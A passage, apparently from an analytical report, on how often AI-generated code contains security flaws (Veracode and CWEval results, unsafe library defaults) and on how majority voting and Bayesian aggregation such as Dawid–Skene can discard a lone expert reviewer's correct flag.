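Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, regularly asks models for code in four languages without mentioning security, then scans the results for SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) put the average security pass rate at about 55%, while more than 95% of the code had correct syntax. Code with correct syntax may still do the wrong thing, so these are not figures for working code.

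In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average pass rate had reached 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, which means they failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

The gain is probably smaller than the announcement suggests. Veracode compared the 73% with a previous high of 68%, GPT-5.5's score in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*. But Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. Those earlier editions used 80 tasks, and on a test of that size one percentage point is less than one task.

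The new average also has problems. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, confirmed that the 18 models' scores average 62%, but found that the scores for the four kinds of flaw average only 50.4%. Veracode may have weighted the scores differently, but it doesn't explain how. It also tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so some of the increase may come from which models were tested. The average across the four kinds of flaw rose by little more than one point.

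The scores vary widely by vulnerability, so they are more informative separately than as an average. In October the models passed 87.4% of the time on weak cryptography, 83.7% on SQL injection, 18% on cross-site scripting and 12.6% on log injection. The log injection result agrees with CWEval's. One comes from a scanner and the other from running the code, so a shared measurement error is unlikely.

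Models now mostly avoid SQL injection, which 65% of developers noticed without a hint. If that pattern holds for other textbook flaws, the ones left in AI-generated code will increasingly be those that only a minority of reviewers recognise. An average that counts all flaws equally is a poor measure of the danger, because a forged log entry usually does less harm than a stolen database.

Models do better when they get help with security. When Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 inside SecGent, its code passed both tests on CWEval 92.1% of the time. The best other method they tried reached about 87%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running the same model with security-focused prompts, reached about 86%. These results cover single functions and known kinds of weakness, but they suggest that much insecure code comes from how people ask for it.

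In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs they obtained from GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. In 2022, Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure. Both studies are still influential, but they used tools that are now several generations old. Later work has confirmed that models write vulnerable code when nobody mentions security, but 40% is no longer a good estimate for any particular model. The CWEval results show how much the rate varies with the model and the weakness.

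### Whether models know that their code is insecure

If a model could identify its own insecure programs, a team could send only those to a specialist. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. After a model wrote a program, they asked it for the probability that the program was secure, then ran functional tests and attacks. If a model were well calibrated, about 80% of the programs it rated 80% likely to be secure would be secure.

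All three models were overconfident. The researchers call it "False Trust" when a model is at least 80% confident in code that turns out not to be secure. This happened for 9% to 17% of the short Python programs and 70% to 83% of the changes to real projects.

The jump is less alarming than it looks because more than the size of the code changed. In the real projects, the models had to repair a known vulnerability, and a repair counted as secure only if the project also compiled and passed its ordinary tests. Some of the misplaced confidence was therefore in patches that didn't work, which a team would discover quickly. The models tested are also older and smaller than the current leaders.

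Letting a model's confidence decide whether a person checks its code would still be unwise. In *Broken by Default*, models recognised 79% of their own vulnerable programs when asked to review them, so a separate review seems more promising than a confidence score. However, the two experiments used different models and programs, and the 79% doesn't account for false alarms.

### Unsafe defaults

One CWEval task shows how a model can inadvertently write code with an unsafe setting. The task is to write a function that reads YAML, a text format common in configuration files. PyYAML, a Python library for reading YAML, has more than one loader. The unsafe loader can create almost any Python object described in the file, so an attacker who controls the file can make the program run commands. The safe loader accepts only plain data such as text, numbers and lists.

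The prompt for the Python version already imports the unsafe loader. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 80% of the working Python programs across all 32 models were vulnerable. About one in five of the programs they inspected called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. The JavaScript version uses a library that is safe by default, and none of its working programs had the flaw.

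The 80% measures how often models accept an unsafe option they are given, not how often they would choose it themselves. Accepting an existing unsafe option is still a realistic mistake, because programmers often ask AI tools to extend existing files.

In another task, the model writes a program to check a signed token, which a website might use to recognise a logged-in user. A secure program accepts only the signing algorithm its developers chose. In Go, 73% of the working programs also accepted other algorithms, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it reads a token, so the models could avoid this flaw without being more careful.

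To prevent cross-site scripting, a program has to escape a user's text, which means converting special characters so that the browser displays them instead of running them as code. Python and Go can do this with a single call, and Google's recent Flash models nearly always wrote secure code in those languages. In C, the model has to write the conversion itself, and every working program from Gemini 3.7 Flash was vulnerable.

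Safe defaults are attractive for a team with few security specialists because they work even if no reviewer notices the problem. If the prompt had imported the safe loader, it would hardly have mattered whether the fifth reviewer took part.

Vague requests leave more of these choices to the model. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three kinds of risky prompt. Some were ambiguous, such as "implement a login API". Some didn't say where the program would run, such as whether a file upload service would be public. Others conflicted with good practice, such as a request to switch off certificate checks. More than 56% of each model's outputs were vulnerable, according to static scanners and expert reviewers.

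Ambiguous requests produced vulnerable code most often, at 66%. Requests that conflicted with good practice did so less often, at 52%, perhaps because an explicit request to turn off a protection makes the danger easier to recognise. The researchers chose the prompts because they were risky and didn't test whether the code worked, so these figures are not comparable with CWEval's.

Adding security guidance to the prompts reduced the vulnerability rate for every model. The guidance was least reliable for requests that conflicted with good practice, where up to 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable, so someone still has to check the output.

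### Accessibility needs its own tests

The percentages above don't measure accessibility. CWEval tests single generated functions for security weaknesses, and Veracode scans for four kinds of security flaw. A model could score 100% on both and still build a sign-in page that a blind person can't use.

The same three methods would work for interfaces. A scanner can find an image with no text description or a form field with no label. A person can go through the page with a keyboard and a screen reader. A paired test for the sign-in button from the first section would click it with a mouse, then try to reach it with the Tab key and press Enter. The current functional tests are equivalent to the mouse click.

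Any rate for accessibility failures would depend on how the failures are detected, at least as much as the security figures do. A scanner can confirm that an image has a description, but not that the description makes sense. Experienced evaluators and the published guidelines also miss problems, as the previous section showed.

Defaults probably affect accessibility too. HTML's built-in button is accessible without extra code, unlike the plain element in the sign-in example. If models treat interface components the way they treated the YAML loaders, giving them accessible components should prevent many failures. The CWEval results don't test this, but it would be easy to test.

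### What a reviewer sees by running the program

Reviewers who try each program once, in the ordinary way, would have no reason to object to any of these:

| Defect | What an ordinary run shows | What would reveal the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked header value | The site saves the visitor's language | A value with a line break adds a second header |
| Log injection | The message appears in the log | A message with a line break creates a fake entry |
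| Slow search pattern | The search finds the right text | A specially built pattern ties up the program |
| Unsafe YAML loader | The program reads its settings | A malicious file runs a command |
| Token check that accepts other algorithms | A valid token works | A token signed with an unapproved algorithm also works |
| Sign-in button made from a plain element | A mouse click signs the user in | The Tab key skips the button |

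In the login example, one of the two answers was secure, but for some flaws reviewers may see only vulnerable answers. All five of Qwen's ordinary attempts at the header task were vulnerable, so any pair of them would have had no safe answer. For log injection, Veracode's 12.6% pass rate implies that, if answers were independent, both would be flawed in about 76% of pairs and exactly one in about 22%. The 76% is probably too low, because answers to the same request tend to share mistakes. When both answers have the flaw, even a unanimous vote for the better one would not record it. A reviewer who noticed the flaw would need a way to report that both answers have it.

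A lone flag is also more likely to be correct when more of the answers are flawed. For the reviewer in the first section's table, 40% of flags were correct when 10% of the answers were flawed. If 30% are flawed, as in the CWEval results, the same reviewer would correctly flag 180 of every 1,000 answers and wrongly flag 70, so 72% of the flags would be correct. This increase applies only to requests prone to the flaw in question, such as those that involve writing a user's text to a header or a log.

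## When does a majority vote discard a correct flag?

A majority vote discards a correct flag whenever fewer than half of the reviewers notice the flaw. If only about one reviewer in five tends to notice it, the vote will usually discard the flag, and adding reviewers makes this more likely. Larger panels are considered more reliable largely because of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, but its conditions hold for only some flaws.

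### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is about a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. It assumes competence, which means that every voter has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half. It also assumes independence, which means that one voter being right doesn't make it any more or less likely that another is. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

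A reviewer can be good at judging sound code but bad at judging flawed code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version of the theorem that accounts for this. It requires each judge in a court to be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For code review, sensitivity and specificity must both be above 50%.

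The competence condition fails when a flaw is hard to see. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 65% of reviewers noticed the SQL injection, but only 21% (14 of 66) noticed the unchecked number of holidays.

### Five reviewers and fifteen

Suppose five such reviewers separately check the holiday program with the unchecked number. The chance that at least three of them flag it is

10 × 0.212³ × 0.788² + 5 × 0.212⁴ × 0.788 + 0.212⁵ ≈ 0.068.

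The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five reviewers flag the flaw, and the 10 and the 5 count the possible combinations of reviewers. A majority therefore flags the flaw about 7% of the time. The chance that at least one reviewer flags it is 1 − 0.788⁵, or about 70%. So in roughly 63% of panels, at least one reviewer raises a correct flag and the vote discards it.

| Chance of flagging the flaw | Unchecked number (21% notice) | SQL injection (65% notice) |
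|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 12% | 72% |
| Majority of 5 | 7% | 76% |
| Majority of 15 | 0.6% | 89% |
| At least one of 5 | 70% | 99% |
| At least one of 15 | 97% | almost 100% |

Adding two reviewers to a panel of three shows why larger panels hurt in one case and help in the other. The new reviewers change the verdict in only two situations. They create a majority if one of the original three flagged the answer and both new reviewers flag it too, and they remove a majority if two of the original three flagged it and neither new reviewer does.

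Out of 1,000 panels reviewing the unchecked number, the new reviewers create a majority for flagging it in about 18 and remove one in about 66, so the number of panels that flag it falls from 116 to 68. Out of 1,000 panels reviewing the injection, they create a majority in about 101 and remove one in 54. The ratio of majorities created to majorities removed always equals the share of reviewers who notice the flaw divided by the share who don't, so larger panels help when more than half of reviewers notice the flaw and hurt when fewer than half do.

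The 21% comes from only 66 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Even at 33%, a majority of five reviewers would catch the flaw only about a fifth of the time, less often than one reviewer alone.

### Why accuracy hides the loss

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers have the unchecked-number flaw, a base rate of 5%. The experiment didn't measure specificity, so assume each reviewer leaves 90% of sound answers unflagged, like the reviewer in the first section's table.

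| Rule | Flaws caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 11 | 95 | 86.6% |
| Majority of 5 | 3 | 8 | 94.5% |
| Majority of 15 | 0.3 | fewer than 1 | 95.0% |
| Never flag anything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |

A team that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement in moving from one reviewer to five. It would benefit from fewer false alarms, but it would also lose most of the correct flags. With fifteen reviewers, the panel is about as accurate and useful as a rule that never flags anything.

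Each reviewer is right about 87% of all answers, so the panel appears to satisfy Condorcet's competence condition. But its accuracy approaches 95%, not 100%, because the reviewers aren't independent across the whole set of answers. They tend to be right together on sound answers and wrong together on flawed ones. Looking only at the flawed answers removes that source of dependence, but on those answers the reviewers fail the competence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between competence and independence, which realistic problems almost never satisfy together.

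If tests on similar code suggest a much higher rate of flawed answers than the panel reports, the vote is probably discarding correct flags. A team can make this comparison without knowing which answers are flawed. In this example, the majority of five flags about 11 or 12 answers in total, although 50 are flawed.

### How many specialists a majority needs

Real panels mix people who know a flaw with people who don't. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, prove a version of Condorcet's theorem for such groups. For flawed answers, their condition is

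(share of specialists) × (1 + 2δ) + 2 × (share of non-specialists) × U > 1.

Here δ is the margin by which every specialist's sensitivity exceeds 50%, so specialists who catch at least 90% of the flaws have a δ of 0.4. U is the minimum sensitivity of the non-specialists. After dividing by two, the condition is that the sum of each group's share times its sensitivity must exceed one half. This means an average reviewer must be more likely than not to flag a flawed answer.

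Sound answers must meet a matching condition. If both conditions hold, and reviewers make mistakes independently on each kind of answer, the majority's error rate approaches zero as the group grows.

If non-specialists never see the flaw, U is zero and the second term disappears. Specialists who are right 90% of the time must then make up more than 1/1.8 of the group, or about 56%. Even specialists who are always right must make up more than half, so an expert minority can't win the vote without votes from non-specialists.

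A majority vote needs a smaller share of specialists when non-specialists notice the flaw more often. If non-specialists notice it 21% of the time, the required share falls to about 42%. In the 2022 experiment, asking reviewers to look for security issues raised detection of the error log flaw from 3% to 46%. If non-specialists improved by that much, the required share would fall from 54% to less than 10%. This is only a rough guide, because the measured groups may already have included some specialists.

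The condition applies to very large groups, and a small panel that satisfies it can still miss many flaws. If three of five reviewers are specialists who each have a 90% chance of flagging a flaw, and the other two never see it, a majority requires all three specialists to flag it. That happens 73% of the time. With nine specialists out of fifteen reviewers, the same 60% share, the chance that a majority flags the flaw rises only to 77%.

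The base rate affects how much the missed flaws lower overall accuracy, but not whether the majority misses them, because it isn't part of the condition. Singer and colleagues' results on existing crowdsourced datasets, which aren't about code, fit this. In the Jigsaw dataset, one class was six times as common as the other, yet majority voting found 92% of the rarer items. In a set of bird images with two almost equally common classes, it found only 55% of the slightly rarer class, despite 39 labels per image.

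Another dataset provides weak evidence that larger groups do worse. Majority voting found a third of the items in the rarest class when each item had about six labels, and a ninth when each had about 20. The evidence is weak because the class appears to contain only nine items and the two sets of labels probably came from different people.

### When AI judges make the same mistakes

The calculations for five and fifteen reviewers also assume that reviewers make errors independently. That is reasonable for people chosen at random who review the same code separately, but less so for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The majority was right on 72% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached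 about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independence predicts fewer than one.

Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise it above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for judges whose errors are positively correlated.

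When a flaw is hard to see, correlation between judges makes a majority more likely to flag it, but also makes it more likely that no judge does. Suppose five AI judges each notice a flaw 21% of the time, with the correlation that Kohli measured. Under a standard model of correlated votes (the beta-binomial), a majority would flag it about 18% of the time, compared with 7% if the judges were independent, but the chance that anyone flags it would fall from 70% to 46%. The vote would discard fewer correct flags, mainly because more flaws would go unnoticed. The correlation may be different for code, which Kohli didn't test.

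Shared mistakes can also produce false flags. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents agreed that a vulnerability existed, until a single test showed that it didn't.

*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) describes a real vulnerability that a majority vote missed. A mistake in how a Linux file system read file sizes let a malformed directory tie up the processor. Two of ten models flagged the code, but the majority rule required six. Both models also flagged the corrected version, so they may not have understood the flaw.

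The same doubt applies to the broader result that, with a threshold of 70%, seven of the ten models each caught more vulnerable code than the panel did. A model can beat any panel on sensitivity by flagging nearly everything. Llama3-8b caught the most vulnerable samples, 286 to the panel's 179, but it recognised only 17 corrected samples as sound, compared with the panel's 136.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, trained five models to detect vulnerabilities and found that each caught some that others missed. But on datasets where vulnerable code was rare, combining the models by voting brought no improvement. The only standard method that helped was boosting, which trains each new model to focus on its predecessors' mistakes.

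### When majority voting is the best rule

Majority voting is popular because it is simple and nobody has to estimate how skilled each reviewer is. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) worked out when it is also as accurate as possible, comparing it with an ideal rule that uses the base rate and the reviewers' true error rates.

In the simplest case, all reviewers have the same error rate, which is below 50% and equal for flawed and sound answers. Majority voting then matches the ideal rule on every item if and only if the base rate of flawed answers lies between the error rate and one minus the error rate. For example, if reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the base rate must be between 10% and 90%.

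A single vote can decide a majority. If three of five reviewers flag an answer and two stay silent, two of the flags cancel the silences and one remains. At a 10% error rate, that flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by nine. If half of all answers are flawed, the odds rise to 9 to 1. If only 5% are flawed, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise only to 9 to 19, so the answer is still more likely to be sound. For majority voting to be optimal at that base rate, reviewers would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time.

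Many labelling tasks meet the condition. On a sentiment dataset with two almost equally common classes and 20 labels per item, majority voting matched the estimated ideal rule on every item and was 94.2% accurate.

Purificato and colleagues' result often doesn't apply to security review, even when flaws are common. They extend it to reviewers who make different numbers of mistakes on flawed and sound answers, but they assume that reviewers are better than chance on both. Reviewers who catch 21% of the flaws don't meet that assumption. They also consider two groups of reviewers with different error rates, but only if both groups are equally good overall at telling flawed answers from sound ones, which excludes a panel with an expert minority.

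"Optimal" here also means making the fewest mistakes, counting a missed vulnerability the same as a false alarm. For the five reviewers in the accuracy table, the most accurate rule would flag an answer only if all five flagged it, and would catch about one flaw in 2,300. Replacing the majority vote with a more accurate rule could therefore make security worse.

Something similar appears in ZenCrowd, a real dataset in which 78.3% of items belong to the common class. Majority voting was 74.0% accurate and, according to Singer and colleagues, found 55.5% of the rarer items. Assigning every item to the common class would have been 78.3% accurate but found none of the rarer items.

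The vote also gives too much weight to silence. An ordinary reviewer who stays silent on 79% of flawed answers and 90% of sound ones provides only weak evidence by staying silent. Suppose the base rate of flawed answers is 5%, and a specialist with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags an answer. The answer is then 83% likely to be flawed. If four ordinary reviewers independently stay silent, that probability falls only to 74%, but a majority vote labels the answer as sound.

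## Why can Bayesian aggregation silence the expert too?

Bayesian aggregation can dismiss a specialist's correct flag, even though it weighs each vote by how often that reviewer is right and so in principle lets one specialist outweigh four colleagues who don't know the flaw. Some versions reduce each reviewer's skill to a single accuracy figure, so not flagging an answer counts as strong evidence that it is safe. Most versions also have no outside record of who is reliable. They estimate reliability from how well the reviewers agree, so they can underrate an expert who is the only one to recognize a flaw.

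### How the Dawid–Skene model works

The best-known method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each doctor makes mistakes when taking a patient's history, even if nobody knows the patient's true answers. Applied to code review, their model has three parts:

- Each answer has a true label, flawed or sound, which nobody observes.
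- A certain share of all answers is flawed (the base rate).
- Each reviewer has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label to flawed answers and to sound ones. With only two labels, the table contains the same information as the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.

The model also assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently on flawed answers, and independently on sound ones.

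If the reviewers' error rates are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is flawed. It starts with the odds implied by the base rate and multiplies them by one number for each reviewer. That number is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) if the reviewer flags the answer and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity if the reviewer doesn't.

If the true labels are known, the error rates are just as easy to work out by counting. Usually both are unknown, so the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm alternates between them:

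1. Start with rough labels, such as the majority vote or the share of reviewers who flagged each answer.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate the base rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as labels, until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that best explain the votes. Those rates may still be wrong, especially if there are few votes.

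The model can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with three annotators and two categories, where category 1 covers 20% of items. Two annotators choose category 1, but they also wrongly choose it for 40% and 30% of category 2 items. The third annotator, who is more accurate, chooses category 2. The model gives category 1 a probability of 11%. If the two categories were equally common, the probability would still be only 34%.

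In this example, the model chooses one good annotator's label over the rarer category. It is less likely to accept a security expert's flag of a rare flaw, because the flaw's low base rate reduces the estimated probability that the flag is correct.

### One flag and four silences

Suppose 5% of answers are flawed. An expert with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags an answer. Four other reviewers, each with a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.98, do not flag it.

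The Dawid–Skene model uses both rates for each reviewer. A simpler model uses only their overall accuracy, which is the base rate times sensitivity plus the share of sound answers times specificity:

- Expert: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9475
- Each other reviewer: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.941

The simpler model assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on flawed and sound answers. Here are both calculations.

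| Step | Separate error rates | One accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before any votes | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526 | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526 |
| Multiply for the expert's flag | 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 | 0.9475 / 0.0525 = 18.05 |
| Multiply for each silence | 0.80 / 0.98 = 0.816 | 0.059 / 0.941 = 0.0627 |
| Multiply for all four silences | 0.816⁴ = 0.444 | 0.0627⁴ = 0.0000155 |
| Final odds | 0.421 | 0.0000147 |
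| Probability of a flaw | 30% | 0.0015% |

The two models treat the expert's flag almost identically, so nearly all of the difference comes from how they treat the other reviewers' silence. Those reviewers are 94.1% accurate mainly because they are right about sound answers. The simpler model applies that figure to flawed answers too, which implies that they miss only 5.9% of flaws, when they actually miss 80%. Each silence therefore divides the odds of a flaw by 16, when it should reduce them by only 18%.

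A reviewer who never flags anything is an extreme case. In the simpler model, their 95% accuracy means that each silence divides the odds of a flaw by 19. With separate error rates, their silence has no effect, because they are silent whether or not the answer is flawed.

In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) found real people who behaved like this. Their data came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label phrases in a text. The players who had admitted to spamming chose the most common label almost every time. The Dawid–Skene model estimated that one such player gave the same label whatever the truth was, so that player's votes had no effect on the labels it inferred.

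Even if the model correctly estimates a 30% probability of a flaw, the expert's flag is lost when the model outputs only the more likely label, because "no flaw" has a probability of 70%. This would happen even without the silent reviewers. If the expert had reviewed the answer alone, the probability of a flaw would have been 49%, still less than the probability of "no flaw".

A team that looks at the probability can do better, because it sees that the flag has raised the probability from 5% to 30%. That may well justify a closer look, depending on how harmful a missed flaw or a false alarm would be. With the simpler model, the team would see a probability thousands of times lower than it was before anyone reviewed the answer.

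When flaws are more common, the choice of model can change the label. If 30% of answers are flawed and the reviewers' error rates stay the same, the model with separate error rates gives a 77% probability that the answer is flawed, while the model with one accuracy figure per reviewer gives 8%.

### Learning who is reliable from the consensus

The 30% figure also depends on having the right error rates. The EM algorithm has to estimate them, and a majority vote is a poor starting point if most reviewers miss the flaw.

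Suppose the same five reviewers check 1,000 answers, 50 of them flawed, and each combination of votes occurs exactly as often as expected. The majority labels only about 8 answers as flawed. If we treat the majority's labels as correct, we get the following estimates.

| | True value | First estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 0.8% |
| Expert's sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Expert's specificity | 95% | 91.5% |
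| Other reviewers' sensitivity | 20% | 54% |
| Other reviewers' specificity | 98% | 97.5% |

The other reviewers' sensitivity looks much higher than it is because most of the flaws they missed now count as sound answers. For the same reason, many of the expert's correct flags now count as false alarms. With these estimates, when only the expert flags an answer, the calculated probability of a flaw is about 0.5% instead of 30%.

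In this example, repeating the steps raises the probability to 1.7% in the second round and 8% in the fifth, when it is still rising. The votes provide some evidence that the expert's flags are informative, because each of the other reviewers is about five times as likely to flag an answer if the expert has flagged it too. With enough answers that all five have reviewed, the estimates should approach the true values.

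If the other reviewers cannot see the flaw at all, they flag flawed answers no more often than sound ones, and the clue disappears. The votes then look the same whether the lone reviewer is an expert or often raises false alarms. More votes of the same kind won't show which is true, so the team needs outside evidence, such as gold items (those with known correct labels).

Real datasets also tend to have far fewer votes from each person. If an expert reviews 40 answers and 5% are flawed, only about two of their reviews provide evidence of their sensitivity. An expert who misses one of those two will appear to catch only half of all flaws.

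*A Correlated Worker Model for Grouped, Imbalanced and Multitask Data* (Nguyen, Wallace and Lease, 2016) describes this problem in a project where volunteers and experts screened 151,224 medical citations for reports of randomised trials. Fewer than 5% of the citations were relevant, and only 156 of the 576 participants had labelled at least five relevant and five irrelevant ones.

The researchers tested how well different methods could estimate each person's error rates from part of the data. A Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene did surprisingly badly when they made no prior assumption about people's skill. Its sensitivity estimates were good when they assumed a sensitivity of about 80%, but that happened to be close to the true average of 78%. The same assumption would be badly wrong for a flaw that only a fifth of reviewers notice.

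Nguyen and colleagues' own method estimates separate averages for experts and novices. When it has little data about someone, it relies more on their group's average. Most of its improvement came from using the groups. This is encouraging for security review because a team usually knows who its security specialists are. But the experiment tested estimates of people's error rates, not the final labels.

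Paun and colleagues' results for Phrase Detectives also suggest that separate groups matter. A handful of skilled players made most of the annotations, and many weaker players made the rest. Switching from majority voting to Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88% to 94%, and raised the average share of items found in each of the four classes from 63% to 87%. A version that pulls everyone's estimated skill towards a single average was only 89% accurate, probably because the players formed two distinct groups.

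So Dawid–Skene can identify a skilled minority from votes alone. But the skilled players made most of the annotations and so largely determined the consensus, an advantage that a security specialist often lacks.

### Difficult items and different kinds of skill

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to catch every flaw. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, allows some items to be harder than others. It gives each reviewer an ability α and each item an easiness β, and the chance that the reviewer labels the item correctly is

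1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

Anyone with positive ability is almost certain to be right on a very easy item, and their chance of being right falls towards 50%, but no lower, as items get harder.

That limit makes GLAD a poor fit for flaws that most reviewers miss. If only 21% of reviewers notice a flaw, GLAD must give most of them negative ability to fit that result, and this would imply that they are usually wrong about sound answers too. The underlying problem, as Singer and colleagues prove, is that GLAD assumes sensitivity and specificity are equal for any given item.

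Treating the answer as difficult wouldn't stop the expert's flag from being overruled. If the reviewers' abilities match the accuracy figures in the worked example, the four silent reviewers together outweigh the expert however difficult the answer is. As difficulty increases, every vote counts for less, so the probability of a flaw rises from almost zero towards the 5% base rate but never exceeds it.

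PLAT does not estimate reviewers' skill. *Imbalanced Multiple Noisy Labeling for Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Sheng, 2013) introduced it for reviewers who are biased towards one label. PLAT applies a threshold to the share of positive labels an item receives, and it needs no information about the reviewers' quality or the base rate. It can therefore accept a flag that a majority would reject, but it gives an expert's flag no more weight than a careless reviewer's.

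Singer and colleagues' own model, CC-Rasch, gives each reviewer one ability for flawed items and another for sound ones. Each item also has a difficulty that depends on its true label. The chance of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

This formula can describe the reviewers in the worked example. If their ability is 1.4 below the difficulty of a flaw, they catch it 20% of the time. If their ability is 3.9 above the difficulty of a sound answer, they leave that answer unflagged 98% of the time. Their silence then counts as only weak evidence of safety, as it should.

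CC-Rasch still has to estimate these numbers from the votes, using the EM algorithm. It starts with all classes set as equally common, which probably makes it more likely to report rare ones.

### How the methods compare

Singer and colleagues tested these methods on 33 crowdsourcing datasets, none of them about security or code. The tasks include judging product reviews, finding relationships in medical text and identifying birds. The main averages use 27 of the datasets, 16 of which have two classes.

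The table gives average results for those 16, and for the four in which one class was at least three times as common as the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on rare items and its accuracy on common items.

| Method | Rare items found (16 datasets) | Balanced accuracy (16 datasets) | Rare items found (4 datasets) | Balanced accuracy (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
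| Majority voting | 73% | 81% | 73% | 79% |
| Dawid–Skene | 81% | 84% | 80% | 81% |
| GLAD | 72% | 81% | 78% | 81% |
| PLAT | 86% | 82% | 88% | 78% |
| CC-Rasch | 86% | 85% | 89% | 80% |

Dawid–Skene finds noticeably more of the rare items than majority voting, so estimating reviewers' skill helps on average. PLAT and CC-Rasch find even more, but on the four unbalanced datasets they also raise many more false alarms. Judging by the averages, CC-Rasch labelled 72% of the common items in those datasets correctly, compared with about 83% for Dawid–Skene.

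If those rates held for 1,000 answers with 50 flaws, Dawid–Skene would catch 40 of them and raise about 166 false alarms. CC-Rasch would catch 44 and raise about 270 false alarms. A team would have to check roughly 100 more sound answers to find four more flaws. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a serious vulnerability, but it means CC-Rasch is not simply the better method.

The trade-off is clearer on some individual datasets. Singer and colleagues report macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed items and false alarms, averaged over the classes. On a dataset about products, CC-Rasch found 83% of the rare items and majority voting found 61%, but CC-Rasch had the lower F1 score, 0.71 compared with 0.77. PLAT found 89% but scored 0.57. Dawid–Skene found 64% and had the best score, 0.84. On negative Amazon reviews, CC-Rasch raised the share of rare items found from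 83% to 94% but lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.76.

GLAD had mixed results on the task of recognising Duchenne smiles in photographs. These smiles involve the muscles around the eyes and signal real enjoyment. In the original experiment by Whitehill and colleagues, GLAD raised accuracy from 72% to 78%. On Singer and colleagues' version of the dataset, GLAD also had the best F1 score, but it found only 62% of the rarer class, while majority voting found 74%.

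Dawid–Skene may need many labels per item to outperform majority voting. On the 11 two-class datasets with at least ten labels per item, it found 83% of the rare items, compared with 73% for majority voting. On the two with fewer than five labels per item, it found 68%, compared with 69% for majority voting. But it doesn't always lose its advantage when labels are scarce. On three sparse datasets with more than two classes, it found 90%, compared with 83% for majority voting.

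The dataset most like the worked example covers loneliness in older adults, with a rare class of 5% and slightly fewer than five labels per item. Learning from the consensus ought to fail under these conditions. Majority voting and CC-Rasch found 80% of the rare items, Dawid–Skene and GLAD found 60%, and PLAT found all of them. But these results are all multiples of 20%, so the dataset may contain as few as five rare items, and the gap between 60% and 80% could be a single item.

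The averages also obscure wide variation between datasets. Some datasets overlap, including two versions of the same bird-labelling task, so the collection provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Singer and colleagues also compared CC-Rasch with two methods that use gold items to measure the reviewers, a weighted majority vote and a version of Dawid–Skene. When the classes were balanced, the weighted vote found about as many items of the rarer class as CC-Rasch did, or more. As the imbalance grew, CC-Rasch found more of these items than either method, and its lead widened.

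They conclude that measuring ability accurately isn't always enough when one class is rare. That is plausible, since neither of the other methods accounts for difficult items. But the comparison counts only the rare items found, which favours a method that accepts more false alarms. The researchers also chose the gold items at random. If 5% of answers are flawed, 100 random gold items contain only about five flawed ones, so the result is weak evidence about gold items chosen to include flaws.

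### When reviewers share blind spots

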